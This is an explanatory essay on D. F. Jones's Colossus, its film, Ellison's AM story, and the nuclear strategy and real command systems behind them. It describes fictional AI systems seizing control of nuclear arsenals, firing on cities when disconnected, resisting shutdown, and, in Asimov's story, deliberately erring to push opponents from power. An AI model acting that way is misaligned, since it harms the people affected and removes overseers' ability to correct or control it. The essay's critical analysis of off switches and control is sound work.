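# Colossus, Guardian and AM: national defense computers that join together and seize control

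## The novels, the film, the short story and the nuclear stand-off behind them

*Colossus*, a 1966 science fiction novel by the British writer D. F. Jones, is about an American computer that receives permanent command of its country's nuclear weapons, links up with its Soviet counterpart, and uses both arsenals to rule the world. Universal Pictures released a film of the book, *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, in 1970. The American writer Harlan Ellison used a similar premise in his 1967 short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", in which the war computers of three powers become a single mind, AM, which kills all but five people and keeps those five to torture.

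Machines that turn on their makers were already an old plot by then. Oddly, the machines in these works come from opposite sides of a war, or something close to one, but aren't hostile to each other.

### Jones's novel

Jones sets the story in the 1990s, in a "United States of North America". Professor Charles Forbin has designed Colossus, a computer sealed inside the Rocky Mountains, and the President gladly gives it permanent control of the nuclear arsenal. Colossus soon reports that the Soviet Union has a similar machine, Guardian. The two computers ask to be linked, and once connected they quickly begin exchanging scientific theories that nobody on either side can follow. Alarmed, the two governments cut the link. Colossus then fires a missile at the Soviet Union, Guardian fires one at Texas, and neither will shoot the missiles down until the link is restored. The leaders give in, and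 the machines take command. Forbin and his colleagues secretly try to disable the warheads, but Colossus finds out and has a Soviet missile fired at Los Angeles. It tells Forbin that people will come to love it. He answers "Never!", but Jones ends the book with a less certain "Never?"

Dennis Feltham Jones (1918–1981) was a former Royal Navy commander, and *Colossus* was his first novel. SF Encyclopedia's *Jones, D F* gives him the title of Commander but treats it as a claim that he held that rank throughout the Second World War. The claim seems exaggerated, since he was born in July 1918 and was 21 when Britain went to war. There is little doubt that he served, because he held a decoration for officers of the naval volunteer reserve.

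Rupert Hart-Davis published *Colossus* in London in 1966. Author Wars' bibliographic entry for the novel takes that date from the notice in the 1968 paperback. Putnam published it in New York in January 1967. Jones wrote two sequels, *The Fall of Colossus* (1974) and *Colossus and the Crab* (1977). SF Encyclopedia rates the first volume the best of the trilogy and says the later ones weaken its warning.

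The first reviewers liked Jones's novel, though they seem to have found the rebellious computer a familiar theme even in 1967. Kirkus Reviews (1967) called the book's impact "stunning" and praised Jones for handling his material with precision and assurance, but described the plot as man "hoist again by his own scientific petard". In the February 1967 issue of the British magazine *SF Impulse*, Alastair Bevan wrote that the theme was well worn but that Jones had made it compulsively readable.

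### The film

The film keeps the novel's Forbin, two machines, severed line and exchange of missiles. Colossus stops the Soviet missile, but the American one destroys a Siberian oil field and the town next to it. The machines then announce that they have fused. Speaking to the whole world as the voice of World Control, they offer people a choice between obedience and death. Colossus has been watching Forbin's side replace the missiles' triggers with fakes, and it detonates two missiles where they stand, one in each country, killing thousands. It also orders the construction of an even larger computer on Crete, whose half million inhabitants must leave (in the novel, the Isle of Wight must be evacuated). Forbin's last word in the film is "Never!", with no question mark.

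Joseph Sargent directed the film, and James Bridges wrote the screenplay. The studio had Charlton Heston or Gregory Peck in mind for Forbin, but according to TCM's *Colossus*, Sargent and the producer, Stanley Chase, insisted on unknown actors because they thought this would make the plot more believable. The part went to Eric Braeden, a German-born actor who had until then worked under his own name, Hans Gudegast.

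The computers on screen were real. Control Data Corporation, an American computer manufacturer, heard that Universal was planning a big film about a computer and lent it equipment and technicians free of charge, in return for having its name visible on every cabinet. The equipment is usually valued at $4.8 million, more than twice the film's $2 million budget. The crew put heaters and dehumidifiers in the sound stage to keep the equipment dry, guards stayed on the set overnight, and nobody could smoke or drink coffee nearby. TCM confirms the loan but gives no sum. A trivia item in TCM's *The Forbin Project* identifies the computer as the studio's own payroll machine, which conflicts with this account and is probably wrong.

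The film did poorly at the box office. It opened in New York in the spring of 1970 as *The Forbin Project*, at one cinema and with no publicity, and took $7,473 in its first week. (Some reference works date it to 1969.) Universal withdrew it, put *Colossus* back into the title and released it again in Los Angeles in August and on 37 New York screens in October. The trade paper *Variety* counted a total of $308,828 from the cinemas it tracked. That isn't the full national gross, but it is very low for a film that cost two million dollars. Moria's *Colossus*, a later review, blames poor distribution, which fits with the unpublicised opening at a single cinema.

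Critics liked the film more than the public did. Vincent Canby of *The New York Times* wrote that it was no *Dr. Strangelove* but was "full of surprising moments of humor and intelligence". The film was also nominated for a Hugo, the award that science fiction fans vote on each year.

Jones probably chose the name Colossus just because he wanted a word for something very big. *Colossus*, an essay on the film on a University of Southern California site, presumes that the name is a tribute to the electronic computer Colossus, which Britain's wartime code-breakers used at Bletchley Park. That seems unlikely unless Jones had heard of the machine through the Navy, because the British government kept it secret until the 1970s.

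### Ellison's story

"I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" begins long after the war. The narrator, Ted, is one of five people whom AM has kept alive for 109 years inside the vast underground complex that makes up its body. It starves them, reshapes their bodies and minds, and won't let them kill themselves. They set out on foot for ice caves where one of them believes there is canned food. They find the cans but have nothing to open them with. One of the men attacks another, and in the chaos Ted realizes that AM is too slow to stop them from killing each other. He and Ellen, the only woman in the group, kill the other three, and then he kills her. AM turns Ted into a soft, mouthless creature that is still conscious but can't harm itself.

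Ellison's story appeared in the March 1967 issue of *IF: Worlds of Science Fiction*, edited by Frederik Pohl. Locus, the science fiction trade magazine, lists a paperback collection with the same title for April of that year. The story won the Hugo for best short story of 1967. Fancyclopedia's *1968 Best Short Story Hugo* records the presentation on 1 September 1968 at Baycon, that year's World Science Fiction Convention, and puts Larry Niven's "The Jigsaw Man" second. The official list, The Hugo Awards' *1968 Hugo Awards*, has only one story in the category besides these two, by Samuel R. Delany.

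Ellison gave two accounts of how long the story took to write. He claimed to have written its 6,500 words in a single night, but in his original introduction he gave the time as a year and a half. The Bedlam Files' *I Have No Mouth And I Must Scream*, an article on a horror fiction site, adds that he spent that time in various hotel rooms. When Toperzer (2013), in *Interview with Harlan Ellison*, put the one-night, one-draft version to him, he didn't correct it and talked about something else. The two accounts conflict unless the night was the last of many. The slower one is less flattering to a writer who enjoyed showing how fast he could work, which is a small reason to prefer it.

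### Earlier stories

Jones and Ellison each combined the idea of computers that run a war with that of computers that join together. Other writers had already used the two ideas separately.

In Bernard Wolfe's novel *Limbo* (1952), the Third World War is a contest between two giant strategy computers, one American and one Soviet, which move armies and bombers about until the people under them revolt. The computers stay enemies to the end. In Fredric Brown's "Answer" (1954), a story about a page long, engineers link all the computers of ninety-six billion planets into one and ask it whether there is a God. It replies that there is one now, and a bolt of lightning kills the man who reaches for the switch. There is no war in the story, and the computers don't choose to join.

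Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) is the nearest ancestor of World Control, though it has neither a war nor a merger. Four Machines manage the economies of the four regions of a united Earth. Small errors appear in their work, and the Machines turn out to be making them on purpose, to ease their opponents out of positions of influence. They have taken charge of humanity for its own good, and Asimov's heroine, the robot psychologist Susan Calvin, thinks this is wonderful.

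Two other works updated this fear. In *Fail-Safe* (1962), a novel by Eugene Burdick and Harvey Wheeler, a technical fault sends American bombers to Moscow and nobody manages to call them all back. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), a deranged general sends the bombers, and the Soviets have built a "doomsday machine" that nobody can switch off and that will automatically destroy life on Earth if a bomb falls. The machine doesn't plan or run a war, but it takes retaliation out of human hands, which is the feature that matters most in *Colossus*. *Colossus (1970)* (2022), a short review from the University of Sydney, places the Forbin film directly after Kubrick's. In its account, *Dr. Strangelove* had shown how easily a nuclear war could start by accident, and the next step was a computer without the madness and stupidity of its human masters. That's a good way to see it, since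 Kubrick's general is the kind of person Colossus is built to replace.

None of these five has two enemies' computers joining forces against both sides. Jones seems to have been the first to use this idea in a well-known work, though earlier examples may exist.

### The nuclear stand-off

Readers in 1966 didn't need anyone to explain why a president might want a machine like this. It takes a little more work now.

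Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening retaliation that would harm the attacker more than the attack could benefit it. Suppose the attacker would gain G from an attack and lose C from retaliation, and puts the chance of retaliation at *p*. Then it should expect a net loss from attacking whenever *p* × C is greater than G. Nuclear weapons make C so large that even a small *p* can deter an attack. If the attacker would lose a hundred times what it could gain, a two percent chance of retaliation is enough. But deterrence fails if *p* is zero, and an attacker can try to make it zero with a surprise attack that destroys the victim's missiles or kills everyone with the authority to fire them.

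Strategists therefore cared a great deal about second strike, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still hit back. One way to get it is to make the weapons hard to destroy. The United States buried missiles in concrete silos, and from 1960 it kept missile submarines hidden at sea. The other way is to fire before the enemy's missiles land.

A bomber took hours to fly between the United States and the Soviet Union, but a long-range missile took about thirty minutes. The American warning radars of the early 1960s, in Greenland, Alaska and northern England, could give roughly fifteen minutes' notice. In that time officers had to decide whether the radar echoes really were missiles, find the president, brief him, get a decision and pass it to the launch crews. A missile from a submarine near the coast would leave them even less time. Leaders had to risk either losing the chance to retaliate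 while they waited to be certain or starting a war over an equipment fault. Hidden submarines relieve much of this pressure because they can fire back the next day, but somebody still has to be alive to give the order.

Computers had already moved into the early part of that sequence. *Creating the Computer*, a history of the industry, says in its chapter *Military Roots* that the American armed services largely financed the development of the computer in the 1950s, and that their most ambitious purchase was SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment. This air-defense network began work in 1958. Radar stations sent their readings down telephone lines to windowless concrete blockhouses, each with a pair of enormous IBM computers inside. The computers turned the readings into moving tracks on a screen, an operator picked out a suspicious one with a light gun, and the machine worked out a course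 for a fighter or an anti-aircraft missile to intercept it. It could also steer the fighter by radio. Neighbouring blockhouses passed tracks to each other automatically as aircraft crossed from one sector to the next. People still made the decision to shoot, hence the "semi" in the name. SAGE was built to stop bombers, and by the time the whole network was running, long-range missiles had made it outdated.

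The two governments had also learned how hard it was to communicate quickly. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the Soviet Union placed nuclear missiles in Cuba and the two countries came close to war, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to transmit, decode and translate. In June 1963 they agreed to set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow, which opened on 30 August. It was a pair of teleprinter links, not the red telephone usually shown in films, because the planners thought written messages would cause fewer misunderstandings than a hurried conversation through interpreters. In Jones's novel, the computers tap the hotline so that the two leaders can no longer use it to plot against them.

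Linking computers over long distances for general use came later. On 29 October 1969 a computer at the University of California, Los Angeles, made the first connection over ARPANET, an experimental network funded by the Pentagon's research agency, to a second computer at the Stanford Research Institute. The operator tried to type "login" and the system crashed after two letters. Four sites were connected by the end of the year, and Frame Rated's *Colossus*, a review of the film, counts 19 linked computers at the end of 1970. Sargent's film was in production when the first connection was made and reached cinemas about six months later. Jones can't have had ARPANET in mind, since his novel was in print three years before the network carried its first message. If he had a real model for computers that exchange information about incoming attacks over a wire, it was more likely SAGE, although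 its computers were all on the same side.

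## Why the characters give a computer irrevocable control of nuclear weapons

SAGE left the decision to shoot with a person, but in *Colossus* the President permanently hands that decision to a computer, and is pleased to do it. He and Forbin justify this with an argument close to one that professional strategists had published a few years before the novel came out, though the decision looks stupid and some reviewers have taken it that way.

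### The President's speech

In the film, the President tells "the people of the entire world" that a machine is now responsible for the defense of the free world. The website Sci-fi interfaces transcribes most of the speech in *Overview — Colossus* (2019). The President says Colossus decides whether an attack is coming based solely on the intelligence it receives. If it decides that one is, it chooses the weapons and fires immediately. He says its decisions are better than any that people can make, because it can take in more knowledge than the greatest genius. He adds that it feels no fear, hate or envy, can't lose its temper, and "cannot act at all so long as there is no threat".

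The film took these last lines almost unchanged from the book but shifted the emphasis. In the passage quoted in Mark Yon's SFFWorld review, *Colossus by D. F. Jones*, the novel uses the words "Above all" to introduce the promise that Colossus can't act without a threat. The film's President gives more weight to its lack of emotion. The novel's emphasis is better, since a machine's lack of emotion isn't very reassuring if it can fire without a threat.

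The President also has reasons that have little to do with how well the machine makes decisions. He expects peace to free people to deal with famine and suffering, and Yon mentions the hope of spending less on the army and more on welfare. He is also glad to hand over the responsibility for millions of lives. Harry Truman kept a sign on his desk saying that the buck stopped there, and the film's President announces that "Colossus will now take that buck". Sci-Fi Film Fiesta's *colossus forbin project 1970* (2020), a scene-by-scene blog post, objects that accepting this responsibility is the point of being a leader. The objection is fair, but it is understandable that a man who might have fifteen minutes to decide whether to kill tens of millions of people would want to give that decision to somebody else.

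Without the speechmaking, the case looks like this:

1. People are too slow and too emotional to make decisions about nuclear war.
2. Colossus sees far more than they do and feels no fear or hate.
3. It can't act unless there is a threat.
4. Any override, meaning a way for people to stop or correct it, would also be a way in for an enemy, so there must be none.
5. Therefore sealing it in makes the country safer.

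### The sealed mountain

Forbin switches Colossus on by himself in the film's opening scene. He then leaves, with nobody remaining inside. The doors close behind him, a drawbridge pulls back, and finally he flips a switch marked "Danger Radiation" on a remote control. Musings of a Middle-Aged Geek (2024), a film blog, describes the result as a radioactive moat around a mainframe with its own nuclear reactor, and says this sounds very unsafe.

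Each part of Colossus's design blocks a different way of stopping it. The Rocky Mountains protect it from missiles. It has its own reactor, so there is no power line for a saboteur to cut. The radiation keeps intruders out, so Colossus doesn't need guards, whom an enemy could bribe or kill. More than 100,000 remote sensors and communication devices monitor radio, microwave, television and satellite traffic, so an enemy couldn't blind Colossus by destroying a few radar stations. Colossus also copes with breakdowns. When one of its infrared satellites loses power on the day of the announcement, Colossus switches to a backup without losing any data.

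Forbin slightly overstates the system's independence when he describes it to the press as "self-sufficient, self-protected, self-generated". People still service the missiles in their silos, and Sci-fi interfaces' *Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI* points out that at first Colossus can launch the missiles but not aim them. But nobody can reach the part that makes the decisions. In 1967, Kirkus Reviews quoted the novel's line that "no human being can touch Colossus".

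In Jones's novel, Forbin, who designed Colossus, tells the President that he has doubts about giving a machine absolute military power. He also has what Kirkus calls "nightmarish apprehensions" about unforeseen side effects. The President dismisses his concerns. The country has already spent ten years on the project, so his objection comes late, and Forbin goes along. The film's Forbin is more confident. At the press conference, he denies that Colossus is capable of creative thought and calls it "a paragon of knowledge" that will serve the country's defense and help with its other problems. This makes him a less interesting character, and it means that nobody in the film argues against the plan before it takes effect.

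### Why give up the power to change one's mind?

The strategists' argument starts with what a president would do after deterrence has failed. Once the enemy's missiles have landed, retaliating would kill tens of millions of people and bring nobody back, so a calm and decent president might decide not to do it. An enemy that expects this restraint has less reason to fear retaliation in the first place.

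The American economist Thomas Schelling, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on conflict, dealt with this kind of problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). His answer was commitment, which means giving up the ability to change one's mind so that others will believe a threat or a promise. For example, an army that burns the bridge behind it strengthens its position because the enemy can see that the army can't retreat and knows it will have to fight for the ground.

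One method Schelling discussed was bargaining through an agent. The agent can have instructions that are hard or impossible to change, so there is no point in pleading with him, or he can have interests of his own. Schelling's example of the second kind was an insurance company, which can threaten to go to court more convincingly than its customer can because it has a reputation to maintain. The President thinks Colossus is an agent with fixed instructions, but it turns out to have interests of its own that differ from his.

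Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force, described an extreme form of commitment in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He imagined a "Doomsday Machine", a device that could destroy all human life, buried thousands of feet underground and connected to a computer with hundreds of sensors across the United States. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded on American soil, the computer would set it off. He also imagined a version with enough information about world affairs to enforce a list of forbidden Soviet acts by destroying the world if any of them occurred. The underground computer with sensors everywhere is very like Colossus. It isn't clear whether Jones had read Kahn, but *Dr. Strangelove* had brought the idea to a wide audience two years before his novel came out.

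Some invented numbers show what a machine like this is for. Say an attacker gains 10 if nobody retaliates and loses 100 if somebody does. With *p* again as the chance of retaliation, the attack is worth, on average,

10 × (1 − *p*) − 100 × *p* = 10 − 110*p*.

The attack's expected value is above zero only if *p* is less than 10/110, or about 9 percent. (Under the earlier rule, the attacker kept its gain even after retaliation, which would put the limit at 10 percent.) If a surprise attack could kill everyone with the authority to fire, or if the survivors would probably see no point in firing, an attacker might estimate *p* at 5 percent. The attack is then worth 4.5 and looks worthwhile. A sealed machine that always retaliates pushes *p* toward 100 percent, where the attack is worth −100.

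An irrevocable threat deters an enemy only if the enemy knows about it. The Soviets in *Dr. Strangelove* have kept their doomsday machine secret, which makes it useless as a deterrent. The President in *Colossus* tells the world about his machine on the first day, but he wrongly assumes that only his side will build one. His government believes it is years ahead of the Russians, then learns that Guardian goes into service the next day. A threat that nobody can withdraw is most useful against an opponent who can still back down. When both sides have made one, a mistake by either machine can start the war. If each machine had a one percent chance a year of firing in error, the chance of at least one error over thirty years would be about 45 percent.

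Kahn himself rejected the Doomsday Machine. He wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, hard to set off by accident, and controllable. The machine did very well on the first few criteria but failed badly on control. He thought a failure, however unlikely, would kill too many people, and too automatically. Colossus is less drastic, since it can fire one missile at one city. But choosing the missile and the city takes judgment, which Kahn's computer didn't need.

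### Does the President's case hold up?

He's right that people are slow for a war in which missiles arrive within half an hour, but hesitation can be more useful than a quick answer, as it was in 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov didn't believe a computer's report of American missiles. Sci-fi interfaces gives him part of the credit for the world's survival.

The President's argument is weaker when he praises Colossus for having no emotions. People who have just seen their cities destroyed might well retaliate out of rage, and an enemy has to allow for that. A reasoner without rage can see that retaliation no longer achieves anything. Kahn's computer avoids this problem because it only counts explosions and doesn't reason at all. Colossus is supposed to weigh the facts and deliver "whatever it considers appropriate", which could turn out to be nothing. The President's claim that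 the machine will judge better than any person could therefore fits poorly with his claim that it will certainly strike back.

The claim about how much Colossus sees is the best supported. In the film, the CIA has noticed only signs of a large Soviet defense project, while Colossus works out that another system exists and where it is. But a machine that decides only on the facts it has will make bad decisions when those facts are wrong, and make them faster than a general would.

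The promise that Colossus can't act without a threat is much weaker. It depends on a rule that Colossus itself applies, though the President talks about it as if it were a physical lock on the missiles. By "threat", Forbin's team means Soviet missiles that have been launched or are about to be, but nothing outside the machine holds it to that meaning, and the machine can learn. In the film, its computing power has grown about two hundredfold, and only the part that imitates human learning isn't working as expected. The officials assume that this won't matter as long as Colossus sticks to its assigned problems. Soon afterwards the two governments cut the link to Guardian, and Colossus fires a missile even though nobody is attacking the United States. Either Colossus can act without a threat or it counts a disconnected line as one, and the difference matters little to the people who relied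 on the promise.

Deterrence also depends on that promise more than the President seems to realize. Schelling wrote in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a threat to shoot someone who takes another step works only if he believes he won't be shot if he stops. Suppose Moscow comes to believe that Colossus has a 90 percent chance of firing at it whatever it does. Holding back is then worth −90 on the scale used above. A surprise attack with a 10 percent chance of knocking Colossus out is worth −89, so attacking becomes slightly better than holding back, even though retaliation is 90 percent likely.

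Jones gives the President's side some good evidence against having an override, because Jack Fisher, a senior mathematician in the office that runs Colossus, is a Soviet spy. If that office had been able to switch the machine off, Moscow might have been able to as well. An override is therefore a possible way in for an enemy, but leaving it out doesn't necessarily make the country safer. The radiation that would kill a Soviet raiding party would also kill an American repair crew, and there is no power line for either the Soviets or Forbin to cut. Sealing the machine is safe only if its owners never need to get in, and nobody in the speech or the press conference gives a reason to believe that.

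Without a working off switch, a mistake in any of the other premises becomes permanent. Suppose the President were wrong about everything else but had kept one. When Colossus asked for a line to Guardian and the two machines began talking in a way that nobody could follow, somebody would get nervous and turn Colossus off. The President would be embarrassed, and the country would have an expensive, unused installation in a mountain.

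### Would anyone build it without an off switch?

Many people who write about *Colossus* find it hard to believe that the characters would give a computer irrevocable control of nuclear weapons. Chris Noessel, the designer who runs Sci-fi interfaces, finds nearly everything else in the film believable once he grants that a machine could be this intelligent. His one major objection is that the engineers made Colossus impossible to unplug. "Who thought this was a good idea?" he asks. He thinks it should have had a panic button, though he admits that deciding who may press it, and when, is not trivial.

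The University of Southern California essay on the film similarly complains that audiences must accept both superpowers have irrevocably given up control of their missiles, and that the American President seems "bizarrely complacent" about it. The essay also finds it strange that nobody doubts the wisdom of leaving everything to the scientists. This criticism fits the film better than the book, in which the chief scientist has doubts. Yon, reviewing the book, still finds its characters too trusting. He would expect years of testing and numerous safeguards, and he judges Jones's reason for omitting the safeguards, that they would make Colossus vulnerable, "plausible, but not great".

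Noessel suggests repairing the film with a few lines of dialogue explaining that the scientists did install inhibitors but Colossus found a way around them. That would make Forbin look more competent, but it would also make the story about a security failure. In Jones's version, Colossus doesn't have to get around any safeguards, because its owners commissioned a machine that would be beyond control.

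The characters give the computer no off switch because they want to commit the country to retaliation that nobody can call off. If the president could switch Colossus off, an enemy could frighten, deceive or kill him before he let it fire. Noessel comes close to this point when he notes the argument that human judgment got the world into the Cold War and that a machine under human control couldn't get it out.

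This reply is good enough to make the characters believable. Intelligent people did take the idea of an irrevocable threat seriously, and a government afraid of a surprise attack could have convinced itself to make one. The reply is a much weaker defense of what they built, because deterrence doesn't require certain retaliation. In the example above, any chance of retaliation over 9 percent is enough. If a spy had an even chance of stealing the off switch and using it during an attack, retaliation would still be 50 percent likely, and the attack would be worth −45.

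But a spy who has stolen the code knows that he has it, so his government doesn't have to gamble on an even chance. It can wait until the theft has succeeded and attack when *p* is close to zero. The President's worry about overrides is therefore more serious than the averages suggest. Splitting the code among several people would reduce it but not eliminate it.

A slow off switch might do better. If turning Colossus off took a week and set off alarms in Washington as soon as anyone began, the switch would be no use to an enemy planning a surprise attack, because the Americans would have days to cancel the shutdown. A frightened president couldn't use it to stop the retaliation during the half hour that missiles were in the air, either. The commitment to retaliate would remain almost intact, and the owners could still correct an ordinary fault. But a slow switch wouldn't save anyone from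 Colossus as Jones wrote it, which would have a week to start firing missiles at the people turning it off. A switch that could beat Colossus would have to work in seconds, and an enemy would want to steal that kind most. So the President faces a dilemma only if he already suspects that the machine might fight back, in which case he shouldn't give it the missiles.

Yon's point about testing is harder to answer. Commitment explains why the President wouldn't want a way back after the handover, but not why he couldn't have run Colossus for a year beforehand with the missiles disconnected. In the film, Colossus announces "THERE IS ANOTHER SYSTEM" while its designers are still celebrating, and Forbin is as surprised as anyone. A trial lasting one afternoon could have shown them that they didn't understand what they had built, though a more cunning machine might have behaved itself until it was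 armed.

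## How much control real governments have given machines over nuclear weapons

Real governments have automated nuclear command bit by bit, unlike the President in *Colossus*, who hands it over in a single speech. As far as outsiders know, no government has let a machine make the final decision to fire. The Soviet Union came closest, in the 1980s, but accounts of its system differ on how close.

### Warning, advice, transmission and decision

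Colossus combines four jobs that real command systems keep apart. It warns of an attack, works out possible responses, decides whether to fire, and sends the order to the missiles.

Machines took over most of the work of detecting missile attacks long ago. Infrared satellites pick up the heat of a missile's engines, radars track it later in flight, and computers turn the data from both into a picture on a screen. Officers then judge whether the picture shows a real attack. Planners also rely on computers to match weapons to targets and to prepare the options a president would choose from.

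Sending the order is largely automatic too. From 1967 to 1991 the United States kept a few missiles with radio transmitters in place of warheads. They could broadcast a launch order if an attack had wrecked the network on the ground, but a person had to give that order first.

People still make the decision to fire nuclear weapons, at least formally. But a president with ten minutes and no other source of information will mostly rely on what the warning system shows him, so a serious enough fault in that system can effectively determine his decision.

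### The Soviet Perimeter system

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, because it feared that a surprise attack would kill everyone with the authority to retaliate. On 13 November 1984, American intelligence watched two Soviet long-range missiles take off 40 minutes apart in what looked like an ordinary test. According to Blair (1993), an American specialist in nuclear command, the launches were a rehearsal of how Perimeter would work in a nuclear war. The first missile carried a transmitter that signaled the second to launch.

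Much of what outsiders know comes from people who built or served the system, above all Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Soviet rocket forces. Put together, the more detailed accounts give this sequence:

1. The leadership, fearing an attack, switches the system on. David Hoffman, in a passage from his book *The Dead Hand* that appears in Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon*, calls this the "permission sanction".
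2. Sensors look for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Hoffman mentions seismic evidence. The Citizen's *Dead Hand's nuclear revenge*, an opinion piece and a weaker source, adds light, radiation and air pressure.
3. If there seems to have been an explosion, the system checks its lines to the General Staff. If they still work, and somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour passes without more signs of attack, it shuts down, on the assumption that someone is alive to give orders. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* describes this step most clearly.
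4. If the lines are dead, the authority to launch passes straight to the duty officers in a deep bunker, a hardened concrete globe, without going through the normal chain of command.
5. If those officers decide to fire, command rockets take off and broadcast the launch signal to the nuclear missiles still in their silos.

On this account, the machine handles the warning and the transmission. It also makes part of the decision, because it determines when a junior officer may fire, though it can't fire by itself.

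Blair's account gives the officers a smaller role. He wrote that the invention allowed thousands of warheads to be launched automatically if the top commanders were dead or incapacitated. The two accounts may differ less than they seem to, because the last step is automatic and nobody at the silos has to do anything once the command rockets are in flight. Where the accounts conflict, Hoffman's seems more likely to be right because it draws on people who worked on Perimeter, although they had an interest in making it look responsible. Hoffman reports that the Soviets considered a version with no officers and rejected it.

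The officers may have had little left to decide. They would have been underground, with the ground shaking and the telephones dead, and nearly everything they knew about the war would have come from the system that had just given them permission to fire. They could still have refused, though, which a fully automatic machine is meant to prevent.

The accounts also differ about what Perimeter was for. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes Yarynich and another Soviet source, Zheleznyakov, who told *Wired* that the system was there to restrain Soviet leaders. A leader who receives an unclear warning can switch Perimeter on and wait to see whether the missiles are real, because he knows that retaliation will follow even if he dies. This is a better explanation than deterrence, since the Soviets kept Perimeter as secret as the doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove*, and a secret system can't deter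 an enemy. The secrecy didn't stop it from restraining Soviet leaders, who all knew about it. This use of automation is much more sensible than the one in *Colossus* because it gives a person time to think.

It is uncertain whether Perimeter is still in use. Blair said in 1993 that the Russians were spending heavily to keep it on combat alert. Nicholas Thompson, who wrote the *Wired* article, later told ABC News that it was still in place but on lower alert (*Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*). Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the Russian rocket forces, has since said that it is functioning and has even been improved, though Warrior Maven points out that it isn't clear what he meant by "functioning" or "improved."

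### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defense headquarters in Colorado and at the Pentagon showed a full-scale Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, followed by the president's emergency command plane, without the president on board. Within about six minutes, officers had checked the satellites and radars and found that none had detected a missile. Data from a simulated attack had got into the live warning system.

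On 3 June 1980, a failing computer chip worth 46 cents caused a false missile warning in the United States. The warning equipment constantly sent out test messages reporting zero missiles, and the chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. Screens showed two missiles, then far more, in numbers that changed erratically. Bomber crews started their engines. The duty officers distrusted the figures because they didn't fit the pattern of an attack, and the sensors showed no missiles.

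On 26 September 1983, new Soviet satellites registered sunlight on high clouds as the engines of American missiles, first one and then four more. Petrov reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and reported a malfunction. He had no power to launch anything himself, and his superiors might have doubted the warning too, but his decision relied on an idea of what a real attack would look like, which the satellite data didn't contain.

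A defender of automation could fairly reply that a machine can compare satellites with radars as well as an officer can. It could have caught both American errors that way, if its designers had thought of it and the fault hadn't affected the comparison. So an automatic system wouldn't act on every false alarm. Suppose that a country has one serious false alarm a decade and that its machine acts on one in ten of them. The chance of a mistaken launch is then 1 percent a year, and over thirty years it is

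1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26 percent.

Now add a person who stops nine in ten of the launches the machine would have made. The yearly chance falls to 0.1 percent, and the thirty-year chance to

1 − 0.999³⁰ ≈ 3 percent.

The rate of one alarm a decade is plausible. The three cases above and the Norwegian research rocket that alarmed Moscow in January 1995 add up to two alarms for each country in about sixteen years, though those years were unusually bad. Both one-in-ten figures are guesses.

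The calculation also treats every year alike, but a false alarm is far more dangerous in a crisis, when everyone half expects an attack. Petrov's false alarm came less than four weeks after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner. The calculation also assumes that the person checks each warning. An officer who has seen the machine be right for years may start to accept its warnings without checking them, and if he stops only half of the mistaken launches, the chance of one over thirty years is 14 percent.

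The biggest omission is that an automatic system might prevent a deliberate attack by making retaliation more certain. If a mistaken launch and a deliberate attack would be equally bad, removing the person is worthwhile only if it lowers the thirty-year chance of a deliberate attack by more than 23 percentage points, the difference between 26 and 3. That is possible only if the chance was above 23 percent to begin with. Someone who thinks a deliberate attack is that likely could reasonably want the machine, but most people who want it don't seem to think the chance is that high.

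### The case for an American dead hand

The best-known modern argument for automation is *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, by two American deterrence specialists, Lowther and McGiffin (2019). The United States designed much of its command system when enemy missiles would have come from deep inside Soviet territory, which left time to react. Hypersonic weapons, stealthy nuclear cruise missiles and military AI are now shrinking that time. Lowther and McGiffin argue that a president may soon be unable to reach a considered decision and send the order before the attack arrives. They therefore proposed an AI system that would detect an attack, decide and direct the forces, using responses settled in advance.

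The best part of the proposal is that the decision is "settled in advance". Lowther and McGiffin can say that the president still makes it, but calmly, months earlier and with advisers in the room, instead of half asleep in six minutes. The President in *Colossus* goes much further and wants a machine that judges each case better than he could. As Schelling's readers would expect, recent experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz, cited in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), suggest that automating nuclear threats may also make them more credible because people have less control over the system.

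The article drew a hostile response. *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) summed up the idea as giving AI control over the launch button. *Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019) replied that an American dead hand "should remain a dead issue". In September 2019, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's AI center and was keen to use AI almost everywhere else, said nuclear command and control was the one area where he would pause.

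The premise about shrinking time is only partly right. A hypersonic glider doesn't reach the United States sooner than an ordinary long-range missile, and satellites can see the rocket that launches it. But it flies low enough to stay out of ground radar's view for longer, which makes the early warning harder to confirm. Stealthy cruise missiles are a more serious worry because they have no bright launch for satellites to see. Even so, a surprise attack wouldn't reach the submarines at sea. If the danger is that everyone with authority might die, a government can give some of that authority to officers in safe places, as the Soviet Union did with Perimeter, without letting a computer fire the missiles.

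Responses settled in advance also have a weakness, because a president can't decide ahead of time whether a particular warning is true. On the morning of the 1979 alarm, the screens showed data from a simulation of a Soviet attack. The data would have matched a list of conditions for retaliation almost perfectly, because people had written them to look like a real attack.

### What governments have promised

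No treaty forbids an arrangement like the one in *Colossus*, but governments have made promises. The most important came in Lima in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). The pledge has no means of verification or enforcement, and it covers only the last of the four jobs, the decision.

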